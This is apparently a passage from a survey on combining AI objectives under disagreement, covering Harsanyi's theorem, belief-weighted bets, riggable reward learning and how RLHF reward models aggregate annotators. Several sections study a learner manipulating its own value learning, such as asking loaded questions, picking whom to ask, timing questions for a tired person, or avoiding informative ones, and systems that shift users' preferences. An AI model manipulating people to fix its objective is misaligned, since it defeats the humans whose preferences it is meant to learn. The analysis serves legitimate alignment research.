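At η = 0.98 the first day's agent loses almost nothing, because it cares very little about what happens after 50 days, and later agents eventually get the occasional play they value. But the agent is no longer dynamically consistent, which could expose it to a money pump. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) suggests a similar kind of forgetting for systems that serve several agents. A society may want its decisions now to be unaffected by how it allocated a resource ten years ago.

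### A bet over a cake

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes of a plan. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) give an example of what happens when beliefs differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon see a cake and must either split it or give all of it to one of them. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour for its own sake.

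| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Give it to Alice if red, to Bob if green | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

Both prefer the second plan, which is in effect a bet on the colour. But no fixed weights will make the robot carry it out. Once the robot has seen the cake, its colour doesn't change what a share is worth to either person, so a fixed weighted sum ranks the options the same way whether the cake is red or green. The robot splits the cake if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, gives it to her if her weight is higher, and gives it to Bob if it is lower. At exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie, and the robot could use the colour to choose between them. But one of those options is to split the cake, and the other is to give it all to the person with the higher weight, so the person with the lower weight can never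 expect more than 20.

Harsanyi's proof treats each plan as one lottery that determines everyone's expected score. It fails here because the bet is a different lottery for Alice than for Bob. The difficulty also affects rules without fixed weights. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) discusses an impossibility theorem about people who all maximise expected utility but differ in both their beliefs and their tastes. The weak form of the Pareto principle applies only when everyone has the same strict preference. Under some technical conditions, an observer who also maximises expected utility can satisfy this form only by adopting one person's probabilities or one person's utilities, and cannot satisfy the strong form at all.

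### Weights that follow predictions

Critch and Russell keep ex ante Pareto and let the weights move. They prove that a policy is Pareto optimal, judged by each party's own beliefs, exactly when there are initial weights w₁ and w₂ such that, after any history h, the robot chooses the action that maximises

w₁P₁(h)E₁[U₁ | h] + w₂P₂(h)E₂[U₂ | h]

Here P₁(h) is the probability Alice originally assigned to the robot's observations, given its actions, and E₁[U₁ | h] is her expected utility from now on under her updated beliefs. Each party's weight therefore grows or shrinks according to how well that party predicted those observations.

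The proof relies on the earlier geometric argument that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of Alice's expected utility and Bob's, each calculated with that person's own beliefs. Such a policy would also be optimal in an imaginary world where a coin with probabilities w₁ and w₂ decides both whose beliefs are right and whose utility counts. An agent in that world would use Bayes' rule to infer from its observations how the coin had landed, and the updated probabilities are the shifting weights.

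Suppose the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red. The weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, so Alice has 90 per cent of the total. Giving her the whole cake is now worth 27 and splitting it is worth 20, so the robot gives her all of it. If Alice had given red a probability of only 60 per cent and Bob 40 per cent, she would have 60 per cent of the weight. Giving her the whole cake would then be worth 18, and the robot would split it. After three independent observations to which Alice had given 90 per cent and Bob 10 per cent, the weights would be 729 to 1. When the parties share all their beliefs, P₁(h) and P₂(h) are always equal, so the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

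As with the discount factors, the agent tracks one multiplier per objective and uses the changing weights to carry out a plan fixed at the start. If Alice and Bob also differ in patience, the agent can multiply the two corrections together.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* tests the rule in a small grid world with two kinds of goal. One party wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The other wants goal 2 and believes a fifth of moves fail because the ground is icy. In a world without slips, the agent first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. In an icy world, the agent's first move slipped. The first party had thought this impossible, so its weight fell to zero immediately and permanently. The rule worked as derived in this toy problem, but it penalizes overconfidence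 severely.

The researchers also used simulations to estimate how much reward the losing party would expect as the run went on. In the world without slips, the second party's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. A party in that position may be tempted to end the cooperation. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* lists further problems. The parties may have an incentive to misreport their beliefs. The rule also assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Someone who knows that the other has seen useful evidence would want to learn from it first.

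A single learner with rival hypotheses about the objective usually has no reason to shift the weights this way, because it evaluates every objective with its own beliefs. Alice's success in predicting the colour of a cake is no evidence that her utility function is the right one to pursue. The imaginary coin makes literal sense only if a hypothesis about the true objective also makes predictions, such as how a person will label two answers, in which case shifting the weights is ordinary learning.

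### Agreement for opposite reasons

Even when the objectives belong to people, it is doubtful that the robot should honour the bet. Mongin calls an agreement like Alice and Bob's spurious unanimity, because they agree on the plan but disagree on every reason for it. In his main example, a poor country with an old way of life must decide whether to accept a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in so many people and products that the old way of life will disappear, and welcomes this. The other group values the old way of life and expects the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening it. Both groups want the bridge, but one of them is wrong about what it will do.

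Mongin argues that an observer should judge an option by people's reasons for preferring it, not by the preference alone. Here those reasons conflict, so the agreement gives the observer no reason to favour or oppose the bridge. Such cases are common. In Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, infinitely many arise whenever two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

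In the cake example, the bet gives the whole cake to either Alice or Bob, so their true expectations add up to 30 whatever the true probability of red. Splitting the cake gives a total of 40. They each expect 27 from the bet only because at least one of them is badly mistaken.

Critch and Russell instead want to make a shared system attractive enough that people or nations do not build rival ones. Alice and Bob decide whether to share a robot based on their beliefs at the time, so a plan that gives each an expected 27 is easier to agree on than one that gives each 20. Ex ante Pareto is a sensible condition for a contract that both have to sign, but it is much less convincing as a guide for someone trying to do what is best for Alice and Bob.

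Mongin also considers a weaker principle, under which unanimous preferences bind the observer only if people agree both on which events are more likely and on which outcomes are better. This avoids the impossibility theorem, but he rejects it because a shared belief can still mislead. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white, and two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. Someone who drew a white ball gives only a 10 per cent chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, because the other ball would also have to be white. If both people report that an even number is unlikely, an observer can infer that both drew white balls and that the number is certainly even, whereas averaging their probabilities would give 10 per cent. In this case, the problem disappears if the two people hear each other's answers and update their beliefs.

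### Using one set of probabilities

Pitis would keep Harsanyi's theorem and replace the parties' beliefs. The combining agent evaluates every objective with a single set of probabilities, such as its own, and so works with the preferences each party would have if it shared those beliefs. Pitis justifies this by arguing that the betting rule gives socially worse results when the agent knows more than the people it serves. If the robot knows that half of all cakes are red, it can calculate that the bet gives Alice and Bob 15 each on average, so it splits the cake. With one set of probabilities, fixed weights are enough again. The argument depends on the agent's beliefs being better than the parties' own, which Alice and Bob may not accept before they hand over control.

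The method also requires the designer to know what people want from outcomes, separately from what they expect to happen. Preferences between plans combine these wants and expectations. If both groups in the bridge example mark "build it" as the better answer, a reward model trained on those labels will score building highly and won't capture their disagreement. Asking people to compare described outcomes, such as the old way of life surviving or disappearing, would reveal the conflict.

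A single correct rate of time preference would solve the discounting problem in the same way. Pitis asks whether there is one and leaves the question open. Such a rate would be harder to defend than a shared set of probabilities, because we can check a forecast against events but not a rate of time preference.

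## Can the combined objective stay stable while the learner is still learning?

Even with one discount factor and one set of probabilities, a learner's weights can change, because credences respond to evidence. In the bet over the cake, the weights depended on how well each party predicted. Here they change because an observation, such as a person's answer to a question, is evidence about which objective is right. A learner that chooses its own observations may be able to influence the credences it ends up with.

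*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that pursue their objective while still learning it. A history is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations, and a learning process maps each complete history to credences. This definition of a learning process is broad enough to cover an agent that writes a goal on the ground and then reads it back as its instructions.

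### A neutral question and a loaded one

Suppose the learner in the running example can choose only between A (10, 0) and B (0, 8), and exactly one objective is right. If it chooses now, it takes A, for an expected score of 6.

The learner could instead ask a neutral question that reveals the right objective. With probability 0.6 the answer is R1, and the learner scores 10 by taking A. Otherwise the answer is R2, and it scores 8 by taking B. The expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, so knowing the answer raises it by 3.2 points.

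The learner could also ask a loaded question that the person always answers with R1. If the learning process accepts this answer at face value, the credence in R1 rises to 1 and the learner takes A. The value of doing this depends on how the learner scores its plans.

| How the learner scores its plans | Choose now | Neutral question | Loaded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the objective it ends up with | 6 | 9.2 | **10** |
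| By the right objective, using its original probabilities | 6 | **9.2** | 6 |
| By 0.6R1 + 0.4R2, whatever the answer | **6** | 4.88 | **6** |

A learner that scores plans by the objective it ends up with prefers the loaded question to the neutral one. It would even give up half a point on each objective to ask it, since 9.5 is more than 9.2. It would then score 9.5 on R1 and −0.5 on R2, although taking A immediately would have scored 10 and 0. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this kind of manipulation motivated value selection. An agent could do it subtly, for instance by choosing whom to ask or waiting until that person is tired.

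Using the original probabilities removes the motive. The person would have answered R1 in any case, so the answer is no evidence for R1. R2 still has a 40 per cent chance of being right, in which case A scores nothing.

However, a designer can easily get this calculation wrong by making the learner score everything by 0.6R1 + 0.4R2, whatever answer it hears. A is then worth 6 and B is worth 3.2. Asking the neutral question leads to A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, for an average of 4.88, so the learner won't ask, even though asking has no penalty and the answer is reliable. The learner is also dynamically inconsistent, because before asking it would like to take A whatever the answer, but if it hears R2 it will take B. Armstrong calls this the naive Cake or Death problem, after a comedy sketch. The correct calculation covers each combination of an answer and a right objective,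 and counts a score on R1 only where R1 is right.

### A consistent learner can still manipulate

Armstrong's value function for learned rewards assigns each policy π the value

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) Σᵢ P(Rᵢ | h) Rᵢ(h)

Here h is a complete history, P(h | π) is its probability under the policy, and P(Rᵢ | h) is the credence that the learning process gives to objective Rᵢ after that history. We score the whole history on each objective, weight each score by the final credence in that objective, and average over the histories that might occur. If the credences never change, this is the same as averaging the reward functions once at the start.

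Armstrong and colleagues point out that the inner sum is a single reward function, defined on complete histories. A learner that maximises V therefore maximises the expected value of one fixed function, so it is dynamically consistent whatever its learning process. This doesn't prevent manipulation, because the learner will carry out a plan to ask a loaded question as reliably as any other plan.

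The protection has to come from P(Rᵢ | h). If the process accepts every answer as true, the loaded question has a value of 10 under V. If the process leaves the credences at 0.6 and 0.4 after an uninformative answer, the value is 6.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the average objective it expects to end up with. With two distinct objectives, R1 and R2, this means the choice of policy can change the expected final credence in R1. Asking the neutral question moves that credence to 1 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4, so the expected credence is still 0.6. Asking the loaded question moves it to 1 with certainty, so a process that accepts the loaded answer is riggable.

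In an unriggable process, expected future credence always equals present credence. The same rule applies to ordinary beliefs. Someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them should already be convinced today. Philosophers call this the reflection principle, and Armstrong calls the version for values "conservation of expected ethics".

A process is uninfluenceable if the credences depend only on the agent's beliefs about facts it cannot change:

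P(Rᵢ | h) = Σ_μ P(Rᵢ | μ) P(μ | h)

Each μ is a possible environment, which determines how the world responds to the agent's actions. The designer specifies P(Rᵢ | μ), the probability that objective Rᵢ is right if the agent is in μ. The history h affects only P(μ | h), the agent's belief about which environment it is in.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a child who asks either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and follows that parent's answer. The same rule can have different properties depending on the child's prior beliefs.

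| The child's belief | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. If the child knows that they disagree, the child chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask. When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each career has a one-half chance of being right whichever parent the child asks. But in one of those combinations, the mother would say banker and the father doctor. Banking is then certain to be right if the child asks her, and medicine if the child asks him, so the right career cannot be a fact about the environment.

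The paper's main results are:

- Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.
- Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average objective after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. The counterpart may need a larger set of environments.
- With an unriggable process, an agent that maximises V never follows a policy that is certain to score lower on every objective than some other policy.
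- A process is riggable exactly when some replacement of its objectives, leaving the way credences move unchanged, would make the agent follow such a policy.

Despite the second result, unriggable learning may not be as good as uninfluenceable learning, because the uninfluenceable counterpart may learn about strange objectives. In the child example, one of these is 1.5 times the banker objective minus 0.5 times the doctor objective.

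Unriggable learning also permits a kind of manipulation. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's objective is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the objectives so that it will want its own side to lose. The credence that white should win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

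Armstrong had already proposed a stronger condition that excludes this. Expected credence must stay the same conditional on any fact, such as the coin landing heads. Given heads, the agent will end up certain that white should win if it leaves the objectives alone, and certain of the opposite if it swaps them. He was unsure how to build an agent that satisfies this condition, and thought the condition might be too strong to be useful.

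Extra information can also make an unriggable process riggable. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a forum essay, gives the example of the child finding one parent's diary. If the diary shows that one parent is more likely than the other to recommend banking, the child can again influence the result by choosing whom to ask. An uninfluenceable process does not have this weakness. If both parents would report the same underlying fact, the diary changes the child's expectation of both answers equally.

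An agent with an unriggable process can also use Q-learning, according to another forum essay, *Reward function learning*, because averaging the objectives at each step, weighted by their current credences, gives a well-defined reward. With a riggable process, the value of an early action can depend on what the agent later does to its credences, and the agent may take further actions only to "justify" what it has already done.

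### Agents that ask too much or too little

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid version of the career choice. Collecting money scores 10 on the banker objective, collecting a stethoscope scores 1 on the doctor objective, and every step subtracts 0.1. The father stands closer to the agent than the mother does. A standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches, and splits its credence equally between the two objectives if it asks neither.

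The researchers compared it with a counterfactual agent, whose objective is whatever the mother would say if the agent walked straight to her. They stipulated that this objective was correct and used it to compute both agents' scores below.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
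| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father because he is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent can already predict the mother's answer, but its credence does not change until she gives it, so it wastes four steps. In the second, it avoids the question because the answer would commit it to the less rewarding career. It calculates that taking the money without asking is worth 4.9. Although these toy problems were built to show the failures, they show that one rule can make an agent either ask pointless questions or deliberately stay ignorant.

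The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy, and the learner's objective is whatever the original process would have produced under that policy. For A and B, the default could be to ask the neutral question. Asking the loaded question is then useless, because the learner can't infer from its answer how the person would have answered the neutral one.

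Armstrong has also proposed compensating the agent for each change of objective. Before it hears an answer, the learner in our example expects a reward of 6. If the answer makes R1 its objective, the compensated objective is R1 − 10 + 6, so it still expects 6 and gains nothing from asking the loaded question. But it gains nothing from the neutral question either, and would not give up even a little reward for an answer worth 3.2. Such an agent also plans as if its current objective will last, so it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a slight gain now.

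### What is the evidence about?

Uninfluenceable learning is only as good as the link between facts and objectives, P(Rᵢ | μ). A process that never changes its credences is uninfluenceable. *Reward function learning* points out that the same is true of a process that finds out what an adult wants and does the opposite, and of one that follows an infant's random answers.

The designer has to choose that link and the prior over environments, and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in advance. The learner cannot use evidence to check the link, because the link determines what counts as evidence about the objective. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants to keep correcting the learner therefore has to accept some opportunity for manipulation.

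Intuition is a poor guide to which learning processes are safe. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a forum essay about the 2020 paper, describes an agent that wants to know what people prefer and meets two guards, one truthful and one a liar. Picking a guard at random and immediately treating the answer as true is a proper learning process, though it may teach the agent the wrong objective. Working out which guard is truthful before asking is riggable, even though it sounds better, because an agent that expects an inconvenient answer could stop before it is sure which guard is truthful, or force that guard to say something else.

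A commenter on the essay raises a different objection. An agent that is permanently certain that its objective is to make people smile has an uninfluenceable learning process, but it still has a reason to give people drugs that make them smile. Uninfluenceable learning removes the motive to manipulate the credences, but not a motive to manipulate people that comes from the objective itself.

The approach also assumes that there is a fact to learn. A commenter on *Reward function learning* denies that any abstract fact about the universe corresponds to "our preferences". When an AI asks people what they want, it learns something, they learn something about themselves, and they form preferences they did not have before. The commenter argues that these effects cannot be cleanly separated, and that people need to form new preferences because their existing ones are contradictory and incomplete.

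If no fact determines whether R1 or R2 is right, a designer could keep the credences at 0.6 and 0.4 in every environment, as Ecoffet and Lehman did for ethical theories. The process is then uninfluenceable, but no answer is worth anything and the learner takes A. Alternatively, the designer could stipulate that the right objective is whatever people would say it is under specified conditions. The neutral question is then worth 3.2 again, but the learner is discovering the result of a procedure the designer chose, so the designer has to defend that procedure on moral grounds.

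### When the person changes too

Later work drops the assumption that people's preferences stay fixed while the system learns them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose evaluations can change, partly because of what the AI does. In one example, Bob initially rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates each further one at 100.

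If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, turning him into a conspiracy theorist loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later step, so it is the best policy over three or more steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks implicitly use this kind of scoring.

Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them when the system learns his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing them to him. The same method could make a therapy chatbot reinforce unhealthy thoughts that a patient would otherwise have come to question.

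Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change. They conclude that each either risks causing undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal policy. They also note that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems welcome. I think this shows that a formula for credences cannot determine by itself whether influence is acceptable. Someone has to judge which changes in a person count as learning and which as manipulation.

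### Is it always worth learning what is right?

In our example, knowing the right objective was valuable. In *The Value of Normative Information*, Russell (2021) asks what follows if such knowledge is always worth having. Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 or risk it on a coin toss that pays 96 or nothing. She gives equal credence to expected utility and to a cautious theory that squares the probabilities of gains, as in McCarthy and colleagues' example. An oracle offers to tell her which theory is correct before she chooses.

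| Option | Expected utility | Cautious theory | Average of the two | Average, using each theory only where it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | **36** | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle first | 40 | 22 | 31 | **40** |

Both theories rank asking below gambling, so any rule that preserves the rankings they share must do the same. But each theory's ranking also takes into account what Rita would do if that theory were wrong. If we count each theory's valuation only in the case where that theory is correct, asking is worth 48 in one case and 32 in the other, an average of 40.

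The same correction applies to ex ante Pareto. The neutral question and a weighted coin both lead to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4. The question is worth 9.2 and the coin 4.88, but Pareto indifference makes them equally good if we calculate expected scores without regard to which objective is right, because both plans then score 6 on R1 and 3.2 on R2. When observations carry information about the right objective, the condition should compare each plan's expected score on R1 given that R1 is right, and likewise for R2.

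Russell uses the value of normative information to argue for hedging between theories. Suppose option X is at least as good as Y whichever theory is correct, and strictly better if a certain theory is correct. Someone who learned the correct theory could then always choose X. If learning it is never harmful, and is strictly helpful when it could rule out a worse choice, X must be better than Y overall. So every theory with some credence must have some influence, at least in breaking ties. This excludes a version of My Favourite Theory that ignores the other theories when the favourite is indifferent.

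If partial answers to normative questions are also always worth having, the combined ranking must come from a sum with one term for each theory. Each term only has to rank options as its theory does, so the weights need not be credences and the terms need not be VNM utilities. The geometric rule also qualifies when scores are positive, because it ranks options the same way as a sum of logarithms.

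Russell then shows that valuing normative information can conflict with valuing facts. Rico has some credence in expected utility and some in the cautious theory. He can keep 23 or take a gamble that pays 23 if expected utility is correct. If the cautious theory is correct, two coin tosses determine what the gamble pays:

- two heads: 96
- heads, then tails: 0
- tails on the first toss: 32

The two options have equal expected utility. Under the cautious theory, the gamble is worth 22, so Rico should keep the 23. But if he sees the first coin, the gamble's value under that theory is 24 after heads and 32 after tails, so he would gamble either way. Looking at the coin is free, but it leads to a choice he now considers worse, so he should refuse to look. The same kind of reversal occurs in the earlier coin tree.

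Russell doesn't settle which principle to give up. One could give no influence to theories that sometimes recommend avoiding information, or accept that a person who is unsure which theory is correct should sometimes avoid learning facts. He notes that the first response turns the usual consistency argument for expected utility into an argument against hedging between all credible theories.

A weighted sum of VNM utilities avoids the conflict, so a learner unsure only about what outcomes are worth can value both kinds of information. The geometric rule passes Russell's test for normative information but still produces reversals when the learner discovers facts. The conflict returns if one of the learner's hypotheses is that people are cautious in the way Rico's second theory describes. Even if that hypothesis only breaks ties, it can make the learner refuse free information about the world.

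## What do reward models compute when people disagree?

In the examples so far, a designer could list the objectives and the credence in each. Usually nobody does this when a reward model learns from many annotators' comparisons, as in RLHF. The model still combines the annotators' objectives, because it fits a single score to each answer. Under idealised conditions, these scores rank the answers by Borda count, the voting rule that MacAskill proposed for moral theories.

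### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley–Terry model predicts choices from score gaps, and training works in the opposite direction. For each comparison, the algorithm computes the logistic loss:

loss = log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they tie, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The algorithm searches for the scores with the smallest total loss. When annotators disagree, no scores fit every choice, so the best-fitting scores are a compromise between the annotators' choices.

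To see which compromise the reward model computes, take a single prompt and assume unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair of responses, and a model that can give each response any score. Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer response y to response z, and let σ(t) be the share that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts will prefer y when its score exceeds z's by t.

1. Raising r(y) slightly changes the average loss in proportion to the sum, over all responses z, of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z).
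2. At the best fit this sum is zero, so y's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. The actual average is y's Borda score on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. If we count a response against itself as a tie, the predicted average is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. One response therefore has a higher learned score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

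Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank X over Y over Z, and 40 per cent rank Y over Z over X.

| Response | Win rate against X | Win rate against Y | Win rate against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | **0.7** |
| Z | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

Y gets the highest score, although most annotators prefer X to Y. The best-fitting scores put Y about 0.31 above X, which implies that 58 per cent of annotators prefer Y to X, but only 40 per cent do. If we remove Z, X leads Y by 0.6 to 0.4.

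The next stage of training can magnify a small lead in score. In the standard formula, a response's final probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If X and Y start out equally likely and β is 10, the trained language model produces Y about 21 times as often as X.

One argument for choosing Y is that nobody ranks it last, while 40 per cent rank X last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, while its critics complain that it favours bland responses. But the reversal when Z is removed is harder to defend, as was the earlier reversal, when option D changed the Borda count's choice.

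### The sample decides who wins

A Borda score is an average over the responses that engineers sample. If they draw both members of each pair independently, Y scores higher than X in this example whenever Z makes up more than a fifth of the draws. Two companies could hire the same annotators and learn opposite rankings of X and Y if one sampled Z 15 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent.

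Language models make this problem worse by producing one answer in many wordings. Suppose the sample contains four wordings of X that people like equally, plus Y and Z. Z is now one response in six, so X ranks first, even though the annotators' opinions of the three answers haven't changed.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that standard reward learning is not robust to such near-duplicates. It proposes a loss that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it, so four wordings of X together count about as much as one response. In an experiment with neural networks, near-duplicates changed the standard model's scores significantly more than the weighted model's.

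The method needs a measure of distance between responses, which the designer has to choose. The guarantee also assumes that people's preferences change only gradually between similar responses. This fails if, for example, Z is a copy of Y with a clumsy last sentence that everybody notices. If X has a weight of one half and Y and Z have a quarter each, Y still beats X by 0.575 to 0.55, so adding a near-copy of Y again reverses the ranking.

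This instability differs from the planning failures in earlier sections. The scores are fixed once training ends, so a policy that maximises their expected value can carry out its plans. The dependence on Z appears when engineers retrain on a new sample, much as rescaling the objectives for each menu changed the learner's choice.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought the Borda result to RLHF. It studies hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion they were told to apply, or a passing error of judgement.

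In their hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to advise American school students on college applications. Most of its users come from wealthy families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose advice they need to figure out how to afford college. The reward model cannot adapt to a student's income because the data did not include it.

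Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators may gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example with X, Y and Z, the 60 per cent could pretend to rank Z above Y. Y's average win rate would then fall from 0.7 to 0.4, Z's would rise to 0.5, and X would win with 0.6. Following one annotator chosen at random would remove this incentive. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each person's utility is a linear function of a response's features, a single model can match the expected welfare effects of this random choice, exactly or as closely as desired.

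Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The spread of the scores showed where the two criteria conflicted. Penalising responses with a wide spread greatly reduced how often the reward model favoured answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The method can detect a conflict, but a designer still has to decide what to do about it.

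### Comparisons do not record strength of preference

Harsanyi's theorem supports a weighted sum of utilities, in which a large gain for a few people can outweigh a small loss for many. The Borda ranking ignores the size of gains and losses, because a comparison records which response someone chose and not how strongly they preferred it. In the running example, suppose R1 represents 60 people and R2 represents 40. If B scored 100 on R2 instead of 8, its weighted sum would rise from 3.2 to 40, well above A's. But nobody's ranking would change, so a reward model trained on their comparisons would still put A first.

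If people choose noisily, their choices carry some information about how strong their preferences are, because someone with a weak preference will sometimes pick the other response. Pooling the choices loses most of this information. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with two types of user. For 70 per cent of users, a response is worth 1 more than the alternative. For the other 30 per cent, it is worth much less, say 10 less. The first group chooses the response 73 per cent of the time and the second almost never, so it gets 51 per cent of all choices. The reward model therefore ranks it above the alternative, although it is worth 2.3 less on average.

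Aouad and colleagues also calculate how much influence each person has when utilities are linear and the feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over all pairs of responses, where p is the probability that they choose a given response from the pair. The people with the strongest preferences therefore have the least influence. On a single pair, someone who chooses one response 73 per cent of the time adds 0.20 to the average, while someone who chooses it 99 per cent of the time adds 0.01.

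Their alternative, the sign estimator, replaces the logistic loss with a count of the comparisons the scores get wrong. It recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, because the majority then always favours the response with the higher average. Aouad and colleagues tested it on simulated annotators modelled on real people, without assuming symmetry. The learned ranking disagreed with the population's true average preferences on 8 per cent of comparisons, against 12 per cent for standard training. But the sign estimator would not help in the 70/30 example, where the majority favours the response with the lower average utility.

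A designer can also collect more information from each person. If one response is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, both average 2, but the geometric rule scores the first at 2 and the second at 1.73. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that one comparison per person cannot identify which response such a rule should rank higher, because an indifferent population and an evenly divided one produce the same pooled data. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is. The time someone takes to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

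Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify estimating a utility function for each person and maximising a weighted sum of these functions. This comes closest to the rule the theorem supports, but the earlier problems of weights, scale and attitudes to risk remain.

### When a unanimous preference loses

If a model can assign any score to each response, standard training respects unanimity. When everybody prefers y to z, y does at least as well as z against every other response, so it has a higher Borda score. Real reward models have to score responses they have never seen, so they compute scores from features, and changing a feature's weight changes many scores at once.

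In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied linear rewards, which multiply each feature by a weight and add the results. They proved that, for a broad class of loss functions including the logistic loss, training can give a response that everybody prefers a lower score than the alternative. Their construction starts with three responses with two features each: a is (2, 1), b is (1, 1) and c is (0, 0). Suppose 60 per cent of people value the sum of the two features, so they rank a over b over c. The other 40 per cent want as little of the first feature as possible, so they rank the responses in reverse. The best linear fit has a weight of about 0.27 on the first feature and zero on the second.

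Suppose we add a near-copy of each response, with the copy of c at (−0.01, 0.02). The majority prefers this copy to c because its features add up to 0.01, and the minority prefers it because it has less of the first feature. But the learned weights barely change, because comparisons between clearly different responses dominate the fit. These comparisons leave almost no weight on the second feature, which was the majority's reason to prefer the copy, so the copy scores slightly below c.

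The same result shows that a trained linear reward can contradict the majority even when another linear reward would agree with the majority on every pair. Ge and colleagues show that if training uses only the majority's choice on each pair, the reward can still contradict unanimous preferences. They propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the remaining response that wins the most majority contests, among those that a linear reward can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference.

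*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes the failure to a limit on the total size of score gaps, so that larger gaps for some comparisons leave less room for others. Disagreement creates this limit because every gap that pleases one side increases the loss from the other. Comparisons that are common, or that involve large differences in features, have the most influence on how training distributes the gaps. More flexible models do not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and suitable limits on their parameters.

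They also find that, for linear rewards, it is restored when the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and the feature differences all have the same length. Majority preferences can still lose under this condition. Engineers could get closer to it by choosing or reweighting their data, although a real dataset will not meet it exactly.

The unanimity result may matter more for a few written principles than for many annotators, who will rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy apply it to such principles by treating each one as a voter. A response could then be both more helpful and less toxic than another and still get a lower reward, so the learner would violate Pareto with only two objectives.

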